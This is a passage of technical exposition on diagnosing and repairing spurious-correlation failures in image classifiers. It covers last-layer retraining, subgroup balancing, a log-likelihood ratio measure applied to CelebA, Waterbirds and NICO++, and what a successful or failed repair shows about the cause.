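Last-layer retraining gained only 2.2 points on the hard images and lost about as much on the easy ones. Fatima and colleagues conclude that current repairs neglect size and position. However, they appear to have retrained the layer on data balanced over size and position as well as background. A more likely explanation is that the earlier layers did not represent small objects well, so reweighting those layers' features could not help much. Training the whole network on balanced data did better on both kinds of image, but the advantage on hard images was only 2.4 points. Most of the improvement came from having any small objects on unfamiliar backgrounds in the training data.

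### What a successful and a failed repair prove

If a repair succeeds, something it changed was contributing to the failure. Painting the background grey changes little else, so the recovery on Waterbirds is strong evidence that the background was a cause. Balancing the subgroups is less specific because it weakens the shortcut, makes a rare subgroup common and may also balance the classes. The gain from balancing supports the diagnosis only to the extent that a control, such as balancing the classes alone, fails to reproduce it. Even when a repair works, the failure may have other causes, as it does in UrbanCars.

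Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, turn this kind of test into a number. They train one network normally and another with extra weight on small subgroups, then compare the probabilities that the two give to the correct labels in the worst subgroup:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{ordinary network})}$$

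*K* is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, so reweighting helps a lot on both. It is −0.47 for NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts, which suggests that the listed correlation is not the main difficulty. This may be why last-layer retraining, the best method on Waterbirds in one published comparison, was the second worst on NICO++. As a check, Bell and colleagues modified Waterbirds, and *K* rose when they strengthened the correlation and fell when they made the backgrounds grey. *K* is less reliable when the attribute labels are wrong, and a low value can also mean that reweighting worked poorly as a fix.

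A failed repair is weaker evidence, because the method may never have removed the model's reliance on the cue. Memorisation, a lack of fresh images, wrong group labels and a badly chosen version all caused repairs to fail in these experiments. Before rejecting a diagnosis, a developer should measure the reliance directly, for example by swapping backgrounds before and after the repair. If the swap changes far fewer answers after the repair but the subgroup still fails, the background was at most a small part of the cause, or another shortcut has taken its place. If the swap changes as many answers as before, the repair has not tested the diagnosis.
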